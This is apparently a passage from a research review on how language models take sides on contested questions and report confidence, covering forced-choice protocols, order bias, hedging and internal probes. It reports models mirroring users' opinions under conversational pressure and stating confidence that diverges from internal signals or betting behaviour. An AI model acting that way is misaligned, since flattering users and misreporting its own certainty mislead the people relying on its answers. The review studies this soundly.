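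The models' shared answers were not always the most popular ones among philosophers. Freeborn found that models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, whereas the largest group of surveyed philosophers, 48%, accepted or leaned toward omnivorism. This makes it harder to explain the models' agreement as deference to the most common expert view. Freeborn is cautious about calling the answers beliefs, since models often play a role suggested by the prompt and may change their answers under pressure in conversation.

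A short answer can both take a side and hedge. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal comparison from January 2025, asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions". DeepSeek R1 chose platonism, the view that abstract objects exist, but added that the opposing view "offers pragmatic alternatives". On aesthetic value, it answered "subjective" but immediately qualified the answer.

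Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, used a different questionnaire and found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. They asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and the world, with 119 possible positions, and repeated the questionnaire ten times. For around half of the positions, either every model chose it every time or no model ever did. All eight described the sociopolitical order as unjust and took an optimistic view of life's worth. The models disagreed about whether morality has a transcendent source, and only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B favoured collectivism.

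The figure of one half probably overstates how much the models agree, because it includes positions that they all rejected. If a question has three options and the models split between two of them, the third still counts as a point of agreement. There are also no human results for this questionnaire. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did compare the models with people on a separate 18-item scale about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which 5,171 adults had completed. The eight models' average scores were closer together than those of the human respondents. Some of this is expected, because eight systems trained on overlapping data are a much less varied group than five thousand people.

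Models may take sides less often when they can say a question is hard to answer. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models' answers to legal-philosophical questions with those of three human annotators, who often disagreed with each other. Models and annotators could choose one of two opposing positions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Where a model and an annotator gave different answers, most models most often chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" when the annotator had taken a side. This was more common than choosing the opposite side or taking a side when the annotator was unsure.

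This is some evidence of caution, but the result covers only cases where a model and an annotator differed, so it does not show how often models chose the uncertain option overall. An uncertain answer may also be reasonable when the annotators themselves are split. The contrast with Newcomb's problem suggests that models' answers depend heavily on the options available. The next section covers prompts that remove the option to abstain.

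### Simulated philosophers

In the tests described so far, models gave their own answers. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether a model can reproduce the variety of views among philosophers when given a description of each person. They collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialisms and where they had studied. They then asked seven models, one of them a specially trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to answer the 100 PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would. The answers were on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept", which Shi and Haupt converted to numbers from 0 to 1.

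The simulated philosophers' answers varied less than the real philosophers' answers. The average variance per question was 0.062 for the real philosophers, compared with 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.026 for GPT-5.1, so the human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' variance. On ten questions, Claude assigned the same view to every philosopher for whom it gave a usable answer. The comparison is imperfect because the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, while the models gave usable answers to between 36% and 70%.

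The models also made philosophers' views too predictable. The strongest correlation Shi and Haupt found between philosophers' backgrounds and their positions was 0.57 among the 277 real philosophers and 0.29 in the full PhilPapers Survey. It was 0.93 for GPT-5.1, which almost always gave philosophers of biology a biological account of personal identity. A simulated philosopher's views were also easier to predict from one another than a real philosopher's. Six underlying dimensions accounted for 22.4% of the variation in the real philosophers' answers and for between 28% and 34% in the models' answers.

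Guessing each philosopher's most likely view could produce some of this. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with about 17% of other philosophers. The best guess is therefore that a specialist is a theist and any other philosopher is not. A model that guessed this way every time would widen the gap from 61 percentage points to 100, while often being right about individuals. Shi and Haupt set the models' temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness of their output and favours the most likely answer every time. They note that more random sampling might restore some variety.

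But best guesses do not explain why four of the models greatly exaggerated how far philosophers of biology prefer a biological account of personal identity. On average, these models put support for that account 43 percentage points higher among philosophers of biology than among other philosophers, although the full survey found no significant difference. The models seem to have relied on a stereotype. Shi and Haupt could not settle the point from their own sample, which contained fewer than five philosophers of biology.

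A less demanding test gave a more favourable result. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements about whether science reveals the true nature of the world. The average views of the simulated and real groups differed by only a few percent. But the simulated people held more coherent sets of views than the real ones, so a model can match a group's average views without capturing how its members disagree.

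Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. They used 3,434 examples, each pairing a philosopher's real answer with its opposite. Training brought the model's correlations between questions much closer to the human pattern, reducing a measure of the mismatch by 60%. But the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher. The training pairs set "accept" against "reject" and "lean toward" against "lean against", so the model could learn from them which side to take but little about how strongly to take it.

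The variance figures also can't show whether the models reduced the philosophers' disagreements or their confidence. Suppose 50 philosophers lean toward a view and 50 lean against it. On the scale from 0 to 1, their answers are 0.75 and 0.25, with a variance of about 0.06. If 93 philosophers accept the view and 7 reject it, the variance is nearly the same. Yet the first group is evenly divided and tentative, while the second is confident and close to a consensus. A model could lower the variance in either group by moving people to the other side or by turning "accept" into "lean toward". Only separate counts of which side people took and how strongly they held their view would show which it had done.

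## What happens when a model must commit to an answer?

In a forced-commitment protocol, researchers make a model choose a side and then ask separately how confident it is. But forcing a choice can change which side the model takes, how it words its answer and how much confidence it reports, so the protocol needs a check for each of these effects.

### The steps of the protocol

Take the economists' proposition about AI and economic growth. A full test of a model's view would go as follows.

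1. State the proposition and its opposite so that nobody can consistently hold both. Otherwise a model that supports each in turn may only be responding to a loose question.
2. Run one version with a neutral option, such as "uncertain", and one without it. The first shows how often the model abstains when it can. The second shows which side it takes on the questions where it would have abstained.
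3. Ask for the choice in a fixed form, such as the letter A or B, so that a program can record the stance without having to interpret caveats.
4. Ask for the probability that the chosen side is right. This distinguishes a 55% yes from a 95% yes.
5. Repeat the same prompt several times, then reverse the order of the options, then change the wording so that "yes" supports the other side. The plain repeats show how much the answer varies by chance, and the other versions show whether it depends on order or phrasing.

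*MillStone* (2025), a test of how open-minded models are on social issues, uses three phrasings of each question, all of which require a choice ("No neutral responses allowed"), and repeats each one with the sides swapped. In one phrasing, the sides change places but A still means support. In another, A stands for whichever side comes first, so the swap changes both the position and the letter of each side. A model biased toward the letter A will therefore give a different pattern of answers from one biased toward the first option.

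A little arithmetic shows why the reversal matters. Suppose that a model's tendency to choose "yes" combines a lean L towards that side and a bias B towards whatever comes first. On the logarithmic scale from the first section,

logit P(yes, when "yes" comes first) = L + B

logit P(yes, when "yes" comes second) = L − B

If the model chooses "yes" in 90% of runs when "yes" is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, the two logits are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, L, is 0.90, which corresponds to choosing "yes" about 71% of the time without the order bias. If the figures were 95% and 5%, L would be zero, but testing only one order would suggest a strong stance that the model does not have. L measures how consistently the model picks a side, not how confident it says it is.

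On a yes-or-no question, a model may answer "no" because of its judgement, the word itself or the option's position, which is usually last. Reversing the options tests only the effect of position. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the bias to order and wording instead of any shift in moral judgement. Researchers also can't apply the same correction to every model, because some are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no", as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found. That paper therefore scores each model on the lower of its accuracies on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero.

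These precautions matter more for some models than for others. In *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of moral decisions, most models had no scenarios with a statistically significant order effect. The exceptions were two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, which had order effects in 9.6% and 8.9% of scenarios. All the models were more stable on moral choices than on other kinds of choices.

Newer models can be less consistent than older ones. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, on choices between a gamble and a sure amount. It measured how much answers varied when the same prompt was repeated and, separately, when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. Both kinds of stability generally fell from one generation to the next, although larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Choosing whether to gamble is very different from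 answering a contested question, but the trend is a reason to keep repeating prompts.

A fixed answer format can also introduce bias. On an agree-disagree scale, a model may tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. For this reason, *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studies political bias, collects free-text answers alongside multiple-choice ones.

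### Hedging under a demanding prompt

The simplest way to make a model commit to an answer is to demand one. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) used 50 subjective questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and 50 objective ones, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every question in all three versions, giving 900 responses. One version invited caveats and nuance, one was the plain question, and one demanded a straight answer: "No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

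GPT-4o-mini then scored every response for hedging, from 0 (a direct statement) to 4 (uncertainty dominates). The table shows the average scores.

| Prompt | Subjective questions | Objective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Plain | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demanding | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The drop from 2.38 to 0.43 is very large, but it compares a prompt that asked for caveats with one that banned them. The plain question is a better baseline, and the drop from there is 1.16 points. Even this smaller drop partly measures instruction-following, because the demanding prompt banned the words the grader counted.

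The results on objective questions, which have known answers, support that interpretation. Inviting caveats raised the average score on these questions from 0.07 to 0.81. When asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, one model gave 100°C and added that this varies with atmospheric pressure. The invitation probably didn't make the models less sure of such facts, so the amount of hedging can change a great deal while certainty stays the same.

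Each model answered each version only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a prompt from random variation on a single question. GPT-4o-mini graded all the responses, including its own. A human rater who scored 100 of them matched its score exactly in 67% of cases and came within one point in 92%. All three models were small, and larger ones may react differently. Most importantly, the scores measure only wording. The models were not asked for probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether their stated confidence would have risen along with their tone.

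Asking for a probability in all three versions of the prompt would help show what changed. A model that reported 65% every time would have changed only its wording. If the figure rose to 90% under the demanding prompt, the demand would have affected its stated confidence too.

Occasionally a model still hedged, but in a different part of its reply. Asked under the demanding prompt whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude Haiku answered that it is not, then added that its straight answer had been misleading because ethics doesn't work that way. The grader gave this reply a 3. It was the only one of the 900 replies in which a model criticised its own compliance, although Gemini sometimes acknowledged the instruction and explained why it would not follow it.

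Asking a model to choose can change the substance of its answer as well as the tone. In an informal test in May 2026, models typically replied vaguely to the question "What are the best jobs for a person to take, morally speaking?" When the tester added that people disagree but that the model should pick an answer using its best judgement, all ten configurations of seven models (including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3) gave definite lists of careers. Seven of the ten lists put work on catastrophic risks from AI at or near the top, and all ten drew to some extent on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers.

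The models' answers would probably have varied more if the instruction had only forced them to pick something. The similarity suggests that they shared a default answer, which their vague replies had hidden. That default may just be the most common answer in text that discusses the "most moral" job in the abstract. The tester later warned that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than they had first seemed. A relative who asked a similar question about charity in her own words got answers that leaned less towards effective altruism. The tester also didn't ask the models how confident they were in their lists.

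### Neutral answers and the model's role

Some models commit even when they have a neutral option. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models about policy issues on which people in the same political camp often disagree. Both sides of each issue are respectable and are normal policy somewhere. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs them. Models answered on a five-point scale from support for one stance to support for the other. They could not back both sides, but they could choose the midpoint to show indifference.

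Both large and small models chose neutrality surprisingly rarely. When they took a stance, they agreed closely with each other, but they were often incoherent. The two stances on an issue like nuclear power have no natural order, so a model with a settled view should choose the same side whichever comes first. A model that rarely chooses neutrality therefore doesn't necessarily hold many firm opinions, and any single answer may change when the question is asked in a different version.

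A model's neutrality also depends on its task. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions from ten datasets on which people are likely to disagree. Five models, now fairly old, answered the questions directly, compared short arguments written for each side, scored the arguments one at a time, and judged a three-round debate between two copies of the same model.

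The table shows how often the models were neutral on 100 public controversies from the website ProCon. When a model answered directly, "neutral" means it called the question debatable. In the other roles, it means the model declared a tie or gave both arguments the same score.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Comparing arguments (%) | Scoring arguments separately (%) | Judging a debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
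| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0.3 | 31.7 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0.3 | 26.0 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13.0 | 30.3 | 37.5 |

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutrality of direct answers may be a facade, but their numbers don't all measure neutrality about the same thing. A judge can consider a policy debatable and still find one essay about it better than the other. When the researchers replaced the essays with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave them very low scores and the judgements became extremely neutral, as one would expect if the judge was mostly marking the quality of the argument.

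They also found that each judge declared ties about equally often whichever models had written the debate, and took this as a sign that the stance came from the judge itself. But a steady rate of ties may only mean that some judges tend to avoid declaring them. It would be stronger evidence if the same side kept winning when the quality of the arguments changed.

In early trials without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side, so its 94% neutral rate depends partly on having that option. Even with the option, it was neutral only 22% of the time on stories about whether one event had caused another, where no more than 70% of human annotators had chosen the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also fell to 22% on these stories, from 90% on the public controversies. Both models seem to have been neutral mainly on recognisably controversial topics, and much less often on obscure questions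 that people also find hard. This pattern fits a learned habit somewhat better than a careful estimate of disagreement, although differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

### Pressure over several turns

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, object to questionnaires altogether. If a model would normally tell a user that it has no personal opinions, a questionnaire still makes it pick an option and counts the pick as a preference. A questionnaire also has no second turn, so it can't show whether the model would abandon its answer as soon as a user argued with it.

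Their alternative is a five-turn conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. They tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, vaccines, free will and a wealth tax. The simulated user is undecided, in favour or against. In the direct version, the user asks for the assistant's opinion, tells the assistant to pick a side by the third turn and keeps increasing the pressure. In the debate version, the user argues about the topic without ever asking for an opinion. Another model reads the transcript and labels the assistant's last reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

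The researchers also labelled every turn in a random sample of conversations to see how answers developed. Only 31.5% of 289 conversations kept the same label throughout. When an undecided user asked directly, assistants had taken a side by the fourth turn in 96% of cases. Mistral Small's delayed choice on Newcomb's problem fits this pattern.

The side an assistant took often depended on the user. Nogueira and colleagues counted an assistant as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user in favour and the user against. The median assistant did this on 50.0% of topics under direct questioning and 78.9% in debate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 5.3% and 7.9%. Under direct questioning, nearly all the large models held their position on the shape of the Earth and on homeopathy, but almost all of them mirrored the user on euthanasia.

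Assistants often abandoned even the positions they had reached with undecided users. When Claude Opus argued for the opposite side in 200 such cases from the debate version, the assistant switched to that side in 71.0% of them. Some of this is noise, since two identical runs of the same conversation gave the same verdict only 79.1% of the time. A good argument can also justify changing one's mind, but that justification is weaker when an assistant yields to arguments from both directions.

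The objection to questionnaires applies most strongly to those that don't let the model decline to answer. In conversations, the user's arguments get mixed up with the assistant's own lean. Asking for a single forced choice, then repeating the question with the options reversed, takes less effort and isolates the lean better. Researchers can then use a conversation to test how long the lean lasts.

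### Confidence after taking a side

Under the protocol, the model gives a probability after making its choice, and making the choice may raise that probability. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each speech, the model that gave it privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3% after the closing speeches.

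Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%. After the closing speeches, the estimates added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their own chance above 75%.

A model could reasonably become more confident during a debate if it noticed that its opponent was weak. Prasad and Nguyen ruled out this explanation by having models debate identical copies of themselves, and average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, most of the excess confidence disappeared, but the average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

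These percentages are the models' estimates of their chances of winning, and the researchers assigned the sides. A model can therefore be confident of winning with a position it considers very unlikely to be true. College debaters in an earlier study started at a similar level, putting their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more from person to person. Separate AI judges read the debates between different models and gave verdicts, but only the debaters stated their confidence after every round. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise came from defending a side and how much from having more text to read.

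Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated the effect of ownership more neatly. They showed six open models a factual multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

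Every model was more confident in an answer when it was presented as the model's own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from token probabilities, 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose a verbal label that they converted to a number. The researchers presented all four options this way, including answers the model would not have chosen, so labeling an answer as the model's own was enough to raise its confidence.

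The size of the effect varied between models, with stated percentages rising by 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The questions had known answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller on contested ones. On these factual questions, confidence was generally closer to accuracy when the answer seemed to come from the user.

One precaution is to ask for the probability in a new conversation and present the answer as someone else's. Another is to have the model defend each side in a separate run. Suppose it gives "yes" a 75% chance of being right after defending "yes", and "no" a 65% chance after defending "no". The two figures add up to 140%, which is 40 points too many. If defending either side inflates confidence equally, each figure is 20 points too high, and the estimate for "yes" falls from a fairly confident 75% to 55%.

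This inflation counteracts confidence compression and could hide it. A model that habitually reports moderate confidence might report higher confidence after a forced choice, even though it has gained no evidence.

### When the model can decline

Models also behave differently when they can decline to answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models to advise a client on whether an asset's price would be higher on a set date in the near future. A model could give a probability, search the web for information available up to the day of the question, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Declining was sensible because the direction of prices over such short periods is close to a coin toss.

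Models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% of the time when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The panel looked relevant but contained almost no information about where the price would go. In a related comparison, an invented panel had nearly the same effect as a real one (36.8% against 37.6%, compared with 24.5% for no panel), so the appearance of evidence seems to have been enough to make models answer more often.

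The 54.0% figure counts any answer that gives a probability, however close to 50%. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the figure fell to 7.5%. So roughly six out of seven of those answers were within 15 points of 50%. The panel mainly affected whether the models gave an answer, and the probabilities they stated hardly changed as it grew.

The average also describes very few of the models. Three of the 12 responded strongly to the panel and two responded weakly. Four did not answer under any panel, and three answered regardless of the panel.

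The models could usually recognise an unpredictable question. When Aggarwal had them classify each such question first, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and then answered only 0.4% of those questions. They declined none of 864 comparable questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. In pilot runs, adding an option labelled "unknowable" or a reminder that 50 meant a coin flip suppressed the panel's effect. A line or two in the prompt can therefore change how careful a model appears.

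### A lean, obedience or an artefact

Forcing a model to answer may reveal an existing preference that a caveat would otherwise obscure. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that most models were uncertain about ambiguous moral choices, but that a few large commercial ones shared clear preferences. If a forced answer from a model like these reflects such a preference, the model should still favor the same option when the options are reversed, the question is reworded or the conversation is new, whatever the user's opinion.

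A model that must answer has to choose even when it favors neither option. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a small company's audit of 42 models, made them choose between two meaningless labels. Their choices depended on the order of the labels, the words used and the surrounding context. A regular pattern of answers is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a view, unless the pattern persists when those features change.

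The answer format can also make a model less cautious. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions, and it did so when the format left room for reasoning. When a rigid format left no room, the model no longer did so reliably, and in one run it answered all 48 unpredictable questions with a probability. One-letter answers are easy to count, but requiring them may lead a model to commit to answers it would not give if it could reason first.

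If a model told to be direct drops its caveats but keeps the same position and probability, it has followed an instruction about style. This could explain the entire drop in hedging from 1.59 to 0.43. If the model's position also changes, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have had no stable position or may have treated the instruction as a hint about the answer the user wanted.

Suppose a model answers yes to every version of the question about economic growth, whoever is asking, and gives a probability of 60% each time. Order effects, obedience and flattery would then be poor explanations for its choice, and it would be fair to say the model leans towards yes. The 60% could still be either a sound estimate or a compressed one.

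## Does the reported number match the model's internal signals and its choices?

A model that gives the economic growth question 60% may have stronger evidence than it reports. If its internal signals point to 90%, or it bets as though the chance were 90%, the reported number leaves out information the model has. If its signals and bets are also near 60%, the uncertainty may be real. This comparison is the test of faithful calibration from the first section. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a match "faithful uncertainty".

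Training could move the internal signal toward the middle along with the reported number, so a middling signal doesn't prove that the uncertainty is justified. A sharp signal shows that the reported number understates the model's evidence only if the signal reflects whether the answer is right, and it may reflect something else.

### What a probe can recover

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a hearing, and the model ended each reply with an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

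They read the internal signal from the model's activations with a small classifier, or probe. The researchers left the forecaster unchanged and trained only the probe, using thousands of questions with known outcomes, so that it learned which patterns of activation tended to accompany correct answers. In its simplest form, a probe of this kind computes

logit(chance the answer is right) = w · x + c

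where x is the list of activations averaged over the text, and training sets the weights w and the constant c. The probe they chose for the forecaster also used information about which activations rise and fall together.

They repeated the test on two general models from the GLM family. The table shows calibration error (lower is better) and a ranking score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

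| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe halved the forecaster's calibration error but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It mostly corrected the scale. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could make much the same correction without looking inside the model. A separate test on mathematics problems supports this, since the probe ranked answers better than the alternatives there, but rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

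The GLM results are better evidence of hidden information because the ranking improved too. Some replies had already mentioned an answer or a probability in their reasoning, where the probe could detect it. With those replies removed, the improvement in ranking was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash.

The forecaster's stated confidence was close to correct below 50% and too high above it, which is not compression. Between the 75% and 93% groups, the logit of stated confidence rises by 1.49 and the logit of the success rate by 1.09, a slope of about 1.4. Some of that may come from random error, as in the human judgments that Erev et al. reanalysed. But the forecaster's average confidence was also about 50% when only 37% of its answers were right, so confidence near the middle of the scale can be too high on open-ended questions.

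Activations don't always predict correctness better than simpler measures do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe reading Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer had a ranking score of 0.59 for correctness, about the same as the 0.62 for token probabilities.

### Answers without reasoning

A model might work out its confidence while writing its reasoning, or have it mostly settled beforehand. To find out which, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer at once by giving it an empty reasoning section. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times normally.

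The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other news sets. Stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions, with no general shift up or down. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Asking this model to think first would therefore mostly produce the same number. When that number is middling, the model could be forming a sound estimate as it reads the question or falling back on a usual number for questions of that type, and these results are consistent with both.

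The written reasoning also did not reliably reflect changes in confidence. When the researchers removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompt, the stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's reading still moved, and 78.5% of the time it moved in the same direction as the stated probability. This is another reason to be cautious about the strong convictions that Gürdal and Torul inferred from models' written justifications.

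### Tracking commitment or correctness

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect how ready it is to commit to an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. In the first, a model answers a factual or academic question and then rates its confidence, without being told about any later decision. In the second, it sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces it with "I don't know".

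Kumaran used the same ranking score as above to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated commitments from abstentions. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = ranking score for the decision − ranking score for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for confidence calculated from token probabilities.

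A gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives half its answers 60% confidence and the other half 80%, and commits only to the 80% answers. Its confidence scores 1 at predicting whether it commits and 0.62 at predicting whether it is right. The gap is 0.38, even though every stated confidence is a sound estimate of correctness.

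Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, token probabilities were the better guide to correctness. The analysis fits a straight line and keeps what is left over:

remainder = stated confidence − (α + β × token-based confidence)

The part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could not account for predicted the decision with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran argues that it should have predicted neither if stated confidence were only a noisier reading of the same evidence. In the reverse analysis, the part of token-based confidence that stated confidence could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

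This shows that stated confidence includes something that affects the decision but has little to do with being right. "Commitment" may not be the right name for it. A model could sincerely mistake a doubtful answer for a solid one at both stages, and that shared error would predict the decision but not correctness, just as the remainder does.

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Token probabilities are a poorer benchmark for these models because their uncertainty is spread over a long text. In four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did, so the evidence for a separate commitment signal is weaker in reasoning models.

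Kumaran then examined Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered and before it saw the request to commit or abstain. A probe predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. The readings fell into two clearly separate groups, and the smaller held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of that direction shared with token probabilities.

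*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests whether models notice corrupted input in the middle of a task. In the models and task studied, stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

This makes hidden certainty harder to identify. A researcher who finds an internal signal much sharper than a model's stated 60% could conclude that the model knows more than it reports, when the signal mostly shows whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran's questions had known answers, which are needed to calculate the gap. If the result carries over to contested questions, a middling number could partly reflect the model's reluctance to commit, which is close to the habit reading.

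### Bets against the stated probability

Researchers can compare a model's choices with its stated confidence even when nobody knows the right answer. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave the models the market's probability and $100, and told them to bet in line with their own beliefs.

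The correct side depends on the market price as well as the model's view. A model that puts an event at 60% should bet against it if the market price implies 70%. When the model's probability p is above the market's probability m, a standard rule for growing capital over many bets, the Kelly criterion, gives the share to stake on "yes":

share = (p − m) / (1 − m)

One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market probability was 45.4%. A model that believed the probability was 55.4% should have staked about $18 on "yes". In a warm-up where the market mispriced a fair coin, six of the seven models always chose the right side, so most of them understood the task.

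On the real questions, no model bet on the side implied by its own stated or token-based probability more than 79% of the time. The GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases. Yet the models mostly bet on the same sides when the betting goal changed, so their bets were consistent with each other but not with the probabilities.

The models might have learned something from the market price, but that alone wouldn't explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that starts at 60% and moves part of the way towards a market price of 45% is still above 45%, so it should still bet "yes". Close calls are a better explanation. If the model's estimate is 47% and the market price is 45%, a three-point drop between prompts reverses the correct bet, and the match rate treats that the same as a reversal from 90%. But close calls can't explain everything, because under the Kelly rule most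 models' bets were further from the ideal amount than if they had bet nothing.

Pal and colleagues also found milder inconsistencies. Models often failed to use a reliable search tool when their confidence was low, and sometimes gave up a high-confidence answer as soon as a user challenged it. Calibration and consistency were only weakly correlated, at 0.17 on average. The researchers suggest that the usual ways of asking for confidence may miss the belief that drives a model's actions, or that the model may have no fixed belief.

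Newer models do much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of deception, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict all the model's answers about that case. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. For the best of these models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

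The same study offers a fairly direct check for compression that affects only the report. Some prompts told a model to act whenever the probability was above a set threshold, between 5% and 33%. Suppose a model acted on its true estimate but compressed its report with a slope of 0.5, as in the first section. With a threshold of 10%, it would start acting when its true estimate passed 10%, which it would report as 25%. With a threshold of 33%, it would start acting at a reported 41%. Smolin and Wilder estimated these switching points for three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the thresholds in the prompts. Weaker models' switching points were further off, and these models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet.

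This makes it unlikely that the strongest model has a much sharper hidden belief on these tasks. The stated probability could still be wrong, because a model can act consistently on a poor estimate. The threshold test doesn't require a known answer, so researchers could try it on the economic growth question. For example, they could ask whether a finance ministry should prepare for faster growth if the chance is above 33%.

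### Confidence in rival claims

Another check is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If two claims can't both be true, their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this effect suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, the presence of a claim in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in that claim.

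Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence, has the model produce rival answers, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and divides by the total. If a model gives 80% to a claim and 80% to its only rival, the total is 160% and the corrected confidence is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.50

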